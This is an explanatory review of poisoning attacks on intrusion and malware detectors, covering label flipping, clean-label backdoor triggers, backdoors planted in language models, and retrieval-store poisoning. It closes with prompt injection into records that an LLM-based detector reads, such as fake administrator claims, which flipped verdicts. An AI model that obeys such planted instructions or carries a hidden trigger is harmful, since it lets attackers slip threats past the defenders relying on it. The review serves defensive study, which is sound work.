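As this detector ages, each new point counts for less, which makes the detector harder to move but also slower to adapt to legitimate changes. Many systems therefore give every new point a constant weight of 1/n. Each attack point then moves the centre by r/n, and 1,000 of them are enough. The difference in the number of attack points the two methods require grows quickly for more distant attacks.

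| Shift the attacker needs | Points needed if the detector keeps all past data | Points needed at a constant weight of 1/1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5r | 649 | 500 |
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved that no attacker can do better than this against either detector. They also studied ways of choosing which old point to discard when a new one arrives. In their simulations, an attacker could still shift the detector at a steady rate when each new point replaced the most similar stored one, even though this rule preserves variety. With many measurements per point, it did worse than the constant-weight rule.

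All the figures in the table assume that no honest traffic pulls the centre back. That would be true only if the attacker supplied everything the detector learned from. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share ν of the points, and that honest points are scattered evenly around the original centre. Once the centre has moved by D radii, an attack point pushes it forward by r/n, while an honest point pulls it back by D × r/n on average. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D, so the centre can't be expected to move farther than

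D = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and one with 10% by about 0.11, no matter how long they try. To move it by a full radius, an attacker needs half of all the traffic. This limit is much more reassuring for a defender than a count of 1,000 or 1,718 points, which a patient attacker can always reach.

The limit can weaken as the centre moves, because the detector may begin to reject honest points on the far side and doesn't learn from points it rejects. With fewer honest points pulling the centre back, it drifts faster. Kloft and Laskov propose suspending learning and restoring a safe state when false alarms exceed a set rate. With that rate at 0.5%, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by at most 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector never rejected an honest point.

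They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack from Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the centre didn't have to move far. An attacker who controlled all the incoming data never had to replace more than 35% of the original training points. When honest traffic was also arriving, the formula predicted that the attacker would need to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of an attack predicted to need 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

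A detector that keeps a separate model for every machine may be easiest to mislead on the machines with the least traffic. Fifteen per cent of requests is a lot of traffic on a busy public website but very little on an internal server that handles a few hundred requests a day.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had already demonstrated slow poisoning on a more complicated detector in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across the network. It treated those patterns as normal and raised an alarm when too much traffic didn't fit them. The simulated attacker planned to flood one route the following week, and prepared by adding junk traffic of widely varying volume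 to that route. Because the junk increased the variation on the route, PCA included it in the patterns that the detector treated as normal.

On clean data the detector missed 4% of the floods. When the junk added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links, it missed 24%. The researchers then tried a strategy they named "Boiling Frog", spreading the poisoning over three weeks and raising the volume by 5% each week. The attacker's chance of escaping detection reached 50%. If the increases compound, the extra traffic reaches about 16% by the third week, so part of the attacker's gain may come from sending more junk. Spreading the poisoning out also helps the attacker because no week looks very different from the one before. A defender who compares each new model only with the previous one could approve them all.

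Some detectors are harder to poison gradually. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found this with autoencoders that monitor industrial control systems and keep learning while in use. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal readings, and the detector raises an alarm when it rebuilds a reading poorly. The exact counts above are for detectors that average their data, so a defender shouldn't apply them to a neural network.

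A neural network that learns continually tends to lose its ability to recognise old attacks if it is trained only on the newest ones, so engineers usually keep a small buffer of labelled examples and mix them into every update. This buffer gives attackers another place to flip labels. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, flipped labels in such a buffer, and the detector's accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053. They report this result "at a 1% budget", which appears to mean the size of the buffer and not the share of labels they flipped.

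The same network scored 0.0052 with no attacker when updated without a buffer, so flipping the labels did about as much damage as removing the buffer. Any operator would notice a detector that is wrong 99% of the time, which makes the attack more useful for sabotage than for getting one threat past the detector. A few flipped labels in a single attack class would be harder to spot, and the detector would relearn them at every update.

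### Which models withstand poisoning

If some types of model tolerate false labels better than others, a defender could choose one of those. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, April 2026) compared four types on traffic from connected devices such as cameras and industrial sensors. The four were logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between classes; a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; a gradient boosting machine, which builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones; and a deep neural network.

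The experiments used three public datasets. CICIoT2023 has about 1.05 million records covering 33 types of attack, Edge-IIoTset has 2.2 million from industrial settings, and the portion of N-BaIoT used has about 1.02 million, including traffic from devices infected by the Mirai and Bashlite botnets. On clean CICIoT2023 data, the random forest was 99.29% accurate, gradient boosting 99.06% and logistic regression 83.88%. On N-BaIoT, the same models scored 91.54%, 99.96% and 90.30%. The two tree-based models and the neural network all scored around 99% or higher on Edge-IIoTset.

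The researchers then retrained the models on data poisoned in four ways. They flipped labels, injected extreme or noisy values, altered malicious records to resemble benign ones (feature impersonation), and added fabricated records with abnormal values (synthetic outliers).

| Model | Label flipping | Extreme values | Feature impersonation | Synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Notable loss, but fairly stable | Stayed high on Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT | Fairly resilient | Largely stable |
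| Gradient boosting | Notable loss, but fairly stable | Stayed high on Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT | Fairly resilient | Largely stable |
| Logistic regression | Among the largest losses | Marked loss on CICIoT2023 | Sharp loss on CICIoT2023 | Moderate loss on CICIoT2023, slight on N-BaIoT |
| Deep neural network | Among the largest losses | Significant loss on CICIoT2023 | Sharp loss on CICIoT2023 | Largely stable |

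Label flipping did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. But Wulnye and colleagues don't state any poison rates. The 40% loss could have come from flipping 5% of the labels or half of them, which are very different threats. Without the rates, the comparison between kinds of poisoning doesn't mean much either. Label flipping may look worst only because they used more of it. The ranking of the models is more informative, as long as all four were trained on the same poisoned data.

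*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) supports that ranking with a test on images of handwritten digits. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The random forest lost no more than 0.75 points at any flip rate from 5% to 20%.

Malware data gave the opposite result. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained ten types of model to sort 8,054 malware samples into seven families, with between 10% and 100% of the labels flipped at random. The random forest was the least robust, and its accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of labels flipped. An SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were flipped, and a simple neural network did slightly better.

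The number of families helps to explain how a model can still work when most of its labels are wrong. If 60% of a family's labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the six other families, each wrong family gets 10% of the labels and the right one keeps 40%. With only two labels, malicious and benign, the wrong label outnumbers the right one once more than 50% are flipped. The SVM's 60% figure therefore doesn't indicate how many false "benign" labels a malware detector can tolerate.

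Studies probably disagree about random forests because they used different data, measurements and settings, so a defender can't pick a safe model from a published ranking.

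## How a hidden marker gets malware accepted

Flipping labels requires some control over them, but an attacker who controls only the content of uploaded files can also get malware accepted. If thousands of harmless files carry the same rare pattern and antivirus engines correctly label them "benign", a model trained on them may learn to treat the pattern as a sign of safety. The attacker then adds the pattern to malware so that the model will accept it.

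Researchers call the learned rule a backdoor and the pattern that activates it a trigger. The trigger might be a small coloured patch in an image classifier, while in a malware classifier it is a particular combination of values for a few features. The attack is called clean-label poisoning because every label is correct.

### What the model learns from marked files

Suppose an SVM gives malicious files positive scores, and its loss for a benign file is max(0, 1 + score). If an attacker adds the trigger to a harmless file that already scores −3, the loss is zero, so giving the trigger a weight would not reduce it. If the file instead resembles malware and scores 1.5, the loss is 2.5. The training algorithm can remove that loss by giving the trigger a weight of −2.5, which lowers the score to −1. This weight causes no mistakes on the malicious files in the training set, because none of them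 carries the trigger. Malware that would otherwise score 2 now scores −0.5 if it carries the trigger, so the classifier accepts it.

A single marked file would rarely have this effect, because most training algorithms also penalise large weights. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, explain in terms of density why a fairly small number can. Files with the trigger occupy a small region of the feature space. Suppose only five of 600,000 training files lie in that region, and the attacker adds 6,000 harmless files there. The attacker then controls about 1% of the training set but more than 99.9% of the files in the region. Files outside the region have little influence there, so training shifts the decision boundary to put the region on the benign side. The attacker needs the fewest files when the region contains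 few ordinary files or lies close to the boundary, where the classifier has only weak evidence either way.

Clean-label attacks are still harder than label flipping, according to *RAMP* (2026), a study of malware detectors. A correctly labelled harmless file usually has plenty of other features that explain its label, so the model may never need to rely on the trigger. The paper cites earlier work in which using harmless files that resembled malware made the attack stronger, as the arithmetic above would suggest. On images, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two clean-label attacks succeeded only 48% and 2% of the time when 10% of the target class carried the trigger.

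### The experiment on Windows programs

Severi and colleagues were among the first to try backdoors on malware classifiers. They used EMBER, a public dataset that describes Windows program files with 2,351 features each. The training set had 600,000 files, half of them malicious. They attacked a gradient boosting model and a neural network, both of which had F1 scores of about 0.99 on clean data.

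They then added a trigger to some of the harmless training files, retrained the models and tested them on malware carrying the same trigger. They counted only malware that the clean model had caught, so detection started at 100%. The table shows how much of this malware the gradient boosting model still detected with triggers of three sizes.

| Marked files in the training set | 4-feature trigger | 8-feature trigger | 16-feature trigger |
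|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,500 (0.25%) | 65.9% | 30.9% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 (0.5%) | 55.9% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 6,000 (1%) | 40.3% | 2.8% | 0.02% |
| 12,000 (2%) | 20.1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |

With 6,000 marked files and an 8-feature trigger, the model missed more than 97% of the marked malware. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, and its false positive rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

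The table also shows that an attacker can make up for having fewer files by using a larger trigger. A defender who knows only the poison rate therefore can't tell how dangerous an attack is.

The neural network was harder to fool, and the size of the trigger mattered more than the number of marked files. At a poison rate of 1%, the most effective method cut the network's detection of marked malware to about 5% with a 32-feature trigger and to less than 1% with a 128-feature trigger. Adding more marked files sometimes weakened the attack. With another method and a 16-feature trigger, detection rose from 21% to 54% as the number of marked files increased from 3,000 to 12,000.

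### What a real attacker could change

In those tests the attacker could alter any feature, which is unrealistic. EMBER produces 2,316 of its 2,351 features by hashing, a scrambling step that makes it very difficult to edit a program to produce a chosen feature value. Many of the remaining 35 depend on each other, and Severi and colleagues could freely change only 17 of them in a working program.

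They also tried attackers who knew less about the classifier.

| What the attacker could do | Gradient boosting model's detection of marked malware |
|---|---|
| Change 17 features; design the trigger on a substitute model | 54.5% |
| Change 17 features; send queries to the real model but not inspect it | 44.6% |
| Change 17 features; use a substitute model, a fifth of the training data and an inconspicuous trigger | Down by about 11 percentage points at a 1% poison rate, and by about 40 at 4% |

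These attacks are much weaker than the headline result, but two of them got about half of the marked malware accepted. That is a serious failure for a detector that had caught all of it, although the attacker couldn't count on any particular file getting through. Every attacker in the study knew which features the classifier used, and Severi and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. A company that builds its own features and keeps them private is probably somewhat safer than these figures suggest.

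Adding a trigger can also break a program. The researchers tried to add one of their 17-feature triggers to 100 harmless programs and succeeded with 75, all of which still behaved harmlessly. Two commercial antivirus products classified those 75 the same way as before, so the labels would have stayed correct. The researchers could add the trigger to only 47 of 100 malicious programs without stopping the malicious behavior. This would inconvenience someone reusing other people's malware more than someone writing their own, who could design it around the trigger.

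The attack also worked on other file types. With 1.5% of the training set poisoned, a random forest that classified PDF documents detected 21% of marked malware on average, though results varied a lot at lower poison rates. A linear classifier for Android apps detected 43% with 2% poisoned.

### Trying to remove the marked files

Severi and colleagues tested three ways of cleaning the training set. The first groups similar files and looks for suspiciously tight clusters. The second, called spectral signatures, scores each file by how far it lies along the main direction in which the benign files vary, then discards the 15% of files with the highest scores. The third, an isolation forest, splits the data at random and flags the files that are easiest to separate from the rest. In each test, the defender used only the 32 most important features, and the attacker had marked 6,000 files using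 the 17 changeable features.

The table gives the results for the gradient boosting model. Before cleaning, the model detected 55.8% of malware with the conspicuous trigger and 83.2% with the inconspicuous one, which imitates combinations of values found in real harmless programs.

| Trigger | Cleaning method | Marked files removed | Harmless files lost | Detection after cleaning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
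| Conspicuous | Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 70.6% |
| Conspicuous | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 66.8% |
| Conspicuous | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99.2% |
| Inconspicuous | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 84.3% |
| Inconspicuous | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 79.3% |
| Inconspicuous | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |

When the trigger was conspicuous, the isolation forest removed every marked file, along with about 4% of the harmless files. But this worked only with the shorter list of features. With all 2,351 features, it found only about 1% of the marked files. A defender therefore has to guess correctly which features the attacker will use.

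None of the three methods found most of the files with the inconspicuous trigger. Severi and colleagues conclude that such attacks are extremely hard to defend against, which is true for these methods. But the inconspicuous trigger was also much less effective, getting about 17% of marked malware accepted, compared with 44% for the conspicuous one. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines this trade-off further and notes that the values given to a fixed set of features can strongly affect both success and detectability.

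Cleaning the training data may help even when it misses most of the poisoned files. On the neural network, spectral signatures removed only 904 of the 6,000 files with the inconspicuous trigger, yet detection of marked malware rose from 84.6% to 96.9%.

### A trigger for one malware family

The trigger in these experiments protects any malware that carries it. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's work but their own. The paper's trigger works only in combination with traits the attacker's malware family already shares. Other malware lacks those traits, so the classifier should still catch it even if it carries the trigger.

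The researchers tested the attack on a neural network that sorted Android apps, using 149,534 apps from 2015 and 2016, including malware from 400 families. The poison rate was 0.1%, or about 100 harmless apps. They chose ten families at random and trained a separate backdoor for each. These are the results for five of those families.

| Attacker's family | Its malware accepted with the trigger | Other malware accepted with the trigger |
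|---|---:|---:|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 74.2% | 12.3% |

The classifier's F1 score on ordinary apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928 for all ten families, compared with 0.926 for the clean model. For three families, the researchers also added two thirds of the family's unmarked samples to the training set, labeled "malicious". The attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time, so defenders can't assume that training on samples of a family will prevent the attack. When the researchers built the triggers into working apps, the attack succeeded 79% to 93% of the time for the same three families.

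A Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor is harder to detect because it protects only one family of malware. Many backdoor tests look for a trigger that makes a model classify almost any malicious input as benign. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a single pattern that changes the verdict on every input. A Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor may have no such pattern. A tester would need to combine the right trigger with malware from the right family, and may have no samples of that family if it is new.

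Yang and colleagues measured this mainly with MNTD, a test for backdoored models. It trains thousands of small models, half of them with randomly chosen backdoors, and then trains another classifier to tell the two halves apart. They report the results as AUC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MNTD scored 0.960 on an ordinary backdoor in the Android classifier and 0.919 on the least conspicuous version of Severi's attack, but less than 0.56 on Jigsaw Puzzle.

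Selectivity probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because MNTD missed the Cussul trigger even though it also got 66% of other families' malware accepted. The comparison wasn't quite even, either. Yang and colleagues used a poison rate of 4% for Severi's attack and only 0.1% to 0.2% for their own. In the test on the ordinary backdoor, they also gave MNTD a rough guide to which features to try. Some of the secrecy may come from using very few poisoned apps and putting the trigger in an unexpected place.

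A defender could test for a backdoor in one family at a time, but Yang and colleagues expect attackers to respond by splitting a family into smaller groups with different triggers. They also suggest removing features that distinguish one malware family from another. Cussul and Tencentprotect closely resemble other malware, which seems to be why their triggers also helped so much malware in other families evade detection. Making all malware look more alike to the classifier could make a selective trigger harder to build, but the classifier may also detect less malware.

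### Other people can use the backdoor

An attacker who plants a general backdoor may also let other attackers exploit the system. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) created new triggers for backdoored image classifiers without access to the original trigger or the training data. The new triggers often worked better than the original. On one classifier with two classes, their trigger succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the attacker's. Clean classifiers resisted the same procedure, so the backdoor had created the weakness.

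Making a trigger didn't take much expertise. In a user study of fifteen people with a computer science background but no experience of backdoors, five used the researchers' method. Their triggers worked 97% of the time on backdoored classifiers and 6% on clean ones. They also judged correctly whether a classifier was backdoored in 89% of cases, so a defender can use the same method as a test. A group that used a standard tool for explaining image classifiers got 52% right, about the same as guessing.

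The method depends on a person noticing odd patches in pictures. Sun and colleagues say it can't be applied directly to triggers that change a whole image, such as colour filters, and a person would find even less to notice in a list of malware features. But many malware classifiers run on customers' computers, where outsiders can study them, so it would be unwise to assume that only the person who planted a backdoor can use it. An outsider would gain less from a selective trigger like Jigsaw Puzzle's, which gives other people's malware less protection.

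### Does the share or the number matter?

Severi and colleagues note that security companies may need tens to hundreds of millions of files to train a good detector. At a poison rate of 1%, an attacker would have to get 600,000 marked files into a training set of 60 million. If the attack depends on the number of marked files rather than their share of the training set, 6,000 might still be enough. The EMBER experiments can't settle this, because the training set stayed the same size, so the number and the share rose together.

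The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The larger models trained on more text, as is usual. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish, and checked whether the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger.

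The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter models and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter ones.

This result applies only indirectly to malware detectors. Producing gibberish is very different from giving a false verdict on malware. The attacker also wrote both the trigger and the response to it, which a clean-label attacker can't do. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

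Another of their experiments is closer to what a detector does. They fine-tuned a finished assistant (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that classifiers that screen requests to language models can be poisoned too.

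A simple model helps to explain why clean data may not dilute a backdoor. Suppose n marked files would have no loss if the trigger had a weight of r. Suppose also that m malicious files happen to carry the same pattern and pull the weight back towards zero, and that the training algorithm penalises large weights with strength λ. If the loss and the penalty both grow with the square of the distance, the trigger ends up with a weight of

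r × n / (n + m + λ).

Clean files without the pattern don't appear in the formula, so adding millions of them doesn't change the result. With n = 250, λ = 100 and no malicious file carrying the pattern, the trigger gets 71% of the weight r. If one malicious file in 10,000 carries the pattern by chance, a training set with 300,000 malicious files has 30 of them, and the figure drops only to 66%. A set with 30 million malicious files has 3,000, and the figure drops to 7%. By this reasoning, the number of poisoned files is what matters for a pattern that malware never contains, while their share of the training set matters more for a common pattern. The share also matters if engineers set the penalty against the average loss instead of the total, because λ then effectively grows with the training set.

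Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small classifier on handwritten digits. The training data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all marked with a white patch and labelled 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. In tests, the classifier labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. This is probably because the classifier could at first associate the label 7 with the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. Once the training data also included clean examples of those shapes with their correct labels, only the patch could explain why some were labelled 7.

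Those poisoned labels were false, so the experiment doesn't show that clean data would strengthen a clean-label attack on a malware detector. Clean data might strengthen one if it included malware that closely resembled the marked harmless files. In an experiment with language models, Clarke and colleagues also found that the backdoor needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, no matter how much clean data they added.

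The minimum number of poisoned examples varies widely between systems. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to put a backdoor into a language model that operates other software. Nothing below 750 poisoned examples worked, even when those 750 made up 49% of the training data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that about 23 examples gave reliable control of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer were enough for one with 7 billion. So 250 examples is not a reliable safety threshold for a malware detector.

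*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned record can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear classifiers and simple neural networks. The attacker sets the record's label. For linear classifiers, the proof requires the record's values to become more extreme as the training set grows, which offsets the dilution from clean data without adding more poisoned records. Much less extreme records worked in the researchers' tests, which included spam and phishing data. The researchers did not study whether a defender would notice these records, and an ordinary check for outliers might catch many of them.

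The share of poisoned examples remains a better measure of some kinds of harm than their number. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that when poisoning without a trigger worsens a language model's general performance, the damage roughly follows a power law in the poison rate. This fits Kearns and Li's older result, which ties a learner's guaranteed error rate to the share of corrupted examples. An attacker who wants to ruin a detector therefore has to add more poison as the clean data grows, which may not be necessary for planting a backdoor.

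The attack also depends on how many poisoned documents reach the training set, which can be far fewer than the attacker sends. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that only about 0.13% of attempts to plant text through web comments would survive the collection and filtering of training data. An attacker who needed 250 documents would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. This is feasible with automated commenting, according to the paper, but that much activity gives defenders more chances to notice.

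No study described here varied both the number of poisoned files and their share of the training set in a clean-label attack on a malware detector, so a defender should plan for the possibility that the number matters. A rule that no outside source may supply more than 0.1% of the training files allows 600 files in a set of 600,000 and 60,000 in a set of 60 million. A fixed maximum number of files per source would keep the limit the same as the training set grows.

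## Poisoned documents in a detector's retrieval store

An attacker may need far fewer records to poison a retrieval store than to poison a training set. A false document competes only with the few others that the search returns with it, so a handful may be enough even if the store holds millions.

### From a connection to a verdict

RAG-IDS, the intrusion detector that Apurba and colleagues built, classifies traffic by looking up similar past traffic. Software first writes 17 measurements of a new connection, including its duration and the number of packets sent each way, as a line of text. Another program converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that similar texts get similar numbers. The system compares this embedding with those of 2,000 records of past connections, adds the results of a keyword search, and picks the five closest records. Each record ends with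 a label, either "benign" or one of nine types of attack. A language model then reads the five records and the new connection, and replies with one of the ten labels.

The detector handles an analyst's question, such as whether 203.0.113.7 is dangerous, in much the same way, except that the model writes an answer instead of choosing a label.

The search ranks records by similarity and doesn't check whether they are true. An attacker could copy the record of a past attack, change its label to "benign" and get the copy into the store, perhaps through an outside threat feed or a knowledge base that several companies share. The copy keeps the attack's measurements, so it is one of the closest matches when a similar attack arrives. The model then receives a record that labels similar traffic as harmless. The false record is hard to notice because harmless connections should rarely retrieve it.

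### How many of the five records must be false?

If the model simply followed the majority, three of the five records would have to be false. Suppose a share *p* of the records that resemble the attack are false, and the search picks among them at random. The chance of getting at least three false records is then

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

This chance is tiny when *p* is small, which would make a retrieval store very hard to poison. Apurba and colleagues measured the actual effect by relabelling attack records as benign and adding them to the store at poison rates from 1% to 30%. They had RAG-IDS classify 499 connections, about 50 from each of the ten classes, and repeated the test with three random seeds. Its macro F1 fell from 0.270 on clean data to 0.167 at a poison rate of 30%.

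| Poison rate | Chance that at least three of five records are false | Measured fall in macro F1, relative to the clean score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.001% | 2% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 17% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 26% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 38% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because macro F1 can fall by more than the share of verdicts that change. But the gap at low poison rates is so wide that the majority model is probably wrong. A language model doesn't have to follow the majority of the records it retrieves. If it mostly followed the closest one, a single false record in that position would be enough to change the verdict, and the damage would roughly match the poison rate, which is much nearer to the measured figures.

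The researchers don't report how many attacks the poisoned system labelled benign, the figure a defender most needs. Some of the drop in score could come from the system mistaking one type of attack for another. They also gave each false record the embedding of the original. A real attacker who submits a record through a feed may not be able to do this, because the system would compute a new embedding from the altered text. However, changing one label probably wouldn't change the embedding much.

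In a further test with one seed, adding one or two false records did not change macro F1. Apurba and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since the model would have received a false record alongside four true ones. A simpler explanation is that a single false record probably reached the model only once or twice in the whole test. The system retrieved five records for each of 499 queries, or 2,495 in total, so each record in the store was retrieved about 1.25 times on average.

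The result therefore offers defenders little reassurance. An attacker who cares only about their own traffic can measure it in advance and plant records that match it. Five such records, only 0.25% of the store, could fill all five places whenever that traffic arrives, though nobody tested this on RAG-IDS.

### Checking whether a label fits its record

A relabelled attack record still looks like an attack, which gives the defender a way to catch it. RAG-IDS includes a label-embedding consistency check based on this idea. Before the attack, the researchers calculated the centre of each class by averaging the embeddings of its clean records. The check measures how far a retrieved record is from every centre. If the nearest centre belongs to a different class from the one on the label, the record gets a penalty of

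(*d*_label − *d*_nearest) / *d*_label,

where *d*_label is the distance to the centre of the class on the label and *d*_nearest is the distance to the nearest centre. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A record labelled benign that lies 0.5 from the benign centre and 0.2 from the centre of an attack class gets a penalty of 0.6. The system multiplies this by 0.3 and subtracts the result from the record's search score. The record stays in the store but may drop out of the top five.

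The full defence also penalises records that don't resemble the query closely enough and records that seem to contain injected instructions. Apurba and colleagues report its success as "recovery", the defended system's macro F1 divided by the undefended system's macro F1 on clean data. Recovery ranges from 1.00 at 1% poison to 0.57 at 30%. The last column of this table gives the same ratio for a poisoned system with no defence.

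| Poison rate | Macro F1, no defence | Macro F1, defended | Reported recovery | "Recovery" with no defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 | | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The system's recovery score was 0.57 with the defence and 0.62 without it, so the 0.57 does not show that the defence restored more than half of what the poison destroyed. From 5% poison upward, the defended system did no better than the undefended one, and at the higher rates it did worse. At 1% it did slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds.

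The researchers acknowledge that the defense can lower the score, because pushing suspicious records down the ranking can also push out useful ones. Based on their tests of the separate parts, the label check appears to cause the drop. With one seed and 30% poison, the label check alone lowered macro F1 from 0.170 to 0.153, while neither of the other two parts lowered it. A simpler filter that discarded every record below a similarity threshold scored even lower, at 0.136.

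The label check can work only if records of the same class lie close together and away from other classes. In RAG-IDS they apparently don't. In a separate test with 200 queries, the five retrieved records included at least one of the correct class only 19% of the time. The store holds equal numbers of all ten classes, so five records picked at random would include the correct class 41% of the time. The closest record was correct for 17.5% of queries, so the other four rarely added a correct match. This suggests that the five usually shared one label and that it was usually wrong. If the classes are this mixed up, many unpoisoned records will lie nearer to the centre of another class, and the check will penalise them too.

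The check might do better where the search works well, but it would still have two weaknesses that Apurba and colleagues point out. An attacker can plant records close to the benign centre, and a defender whose store is already poisoned can't calculate the centres from clean data.

RAG-IDS was also a poor detector before anyone attacked it. On the same 499 connections, an ordinary gradient boosting model had a macro F1 of 0.678 and a random forest 0.632, compared with 0.270 for RAG-IDS on clean data. Replacing the gradient boosting model with RAG-IDS would therefore lower macro F1 far more than 30% poisoning then would. RAG-IDS also takes about 1.9 seconds per connection, nearly all of it for the language model. The researchers suggest putting RAG-IDS behind an ordinary detector, where it could explain alerts to analysts, rather than using it as a replacement. They used a small language model,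 Mistral 7B, and a stronger one might well give better results.

### Instructions inside a stored record

Apurba and colleagues also tested prompt injection by adding one of five kinds of instruction to a retrieved record. These included a false claim of administrator authority and a polite note that the security team had already checked the traffic. The instructions flipped 0.6% to 2.4% of verdicts when the model read the altered record along with four clean ones, and 35% to 55% when it read the altered record alone.

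Reading more records therefore seems to protect the model from a single injected instruction, at least when the other records are honest. The defence, which reorders the records but never removes the instruction from the text, added no protection. With one record there was nothing to reorder, so the scores didn't change. With five, reordering again disturbed the honest records, and macro F1 fell from 0.240 to 0.161 for the claim of administrator authority.

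### Texts written for one question

The attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) needed far fewer false documents. The researchers targeted systems that answer general-knowledge questions from stores of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. For each of 100 questions per store, they chose a wrong answer and had a language model write five short passages supporting it. Each passage had to resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it, and had to lead a model to the wrong answer when it was the only text the model read. In the version described here, the attacker couldn't see the store, the search software or the answering model.

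The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions with the smallest store and 91% with the largest. Zou and colleagues then varied how many of the five retrieved texts were false.

| False passages among the five retrieved | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 100% |

The system gave the answer in a single false passage over that in four honest ones almost half the time, so the majority model fails here too. Some of the honest passages may have been little help, since the system answered only 70% of these questions correctly without an attack. A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), describes an attack designed to use only one text per question and reports that it outperforms earlier attacks.

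RAG-IDS resisted small numbers of false records mainly because of how the researchers chose those records. At 30% poison, the 600 relabelled records were spread across many kinds of attack traffic, so only a few could match any one query. The five passages in *PoisonedRAG* were all aimed at the same five places and filled 96% of them. They also supported the false answer in plain language, while a relabelled record is a row of measurements with one changed word at the end.

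The share of poisoned documents in the whole store is a poor guide to the danger. Zou and colleagues added about 500 poisoned passages to 2.7 million texts, or roughly 0.02%. A better measure is how many of the documents retrieved for one question could come from the same outsider.

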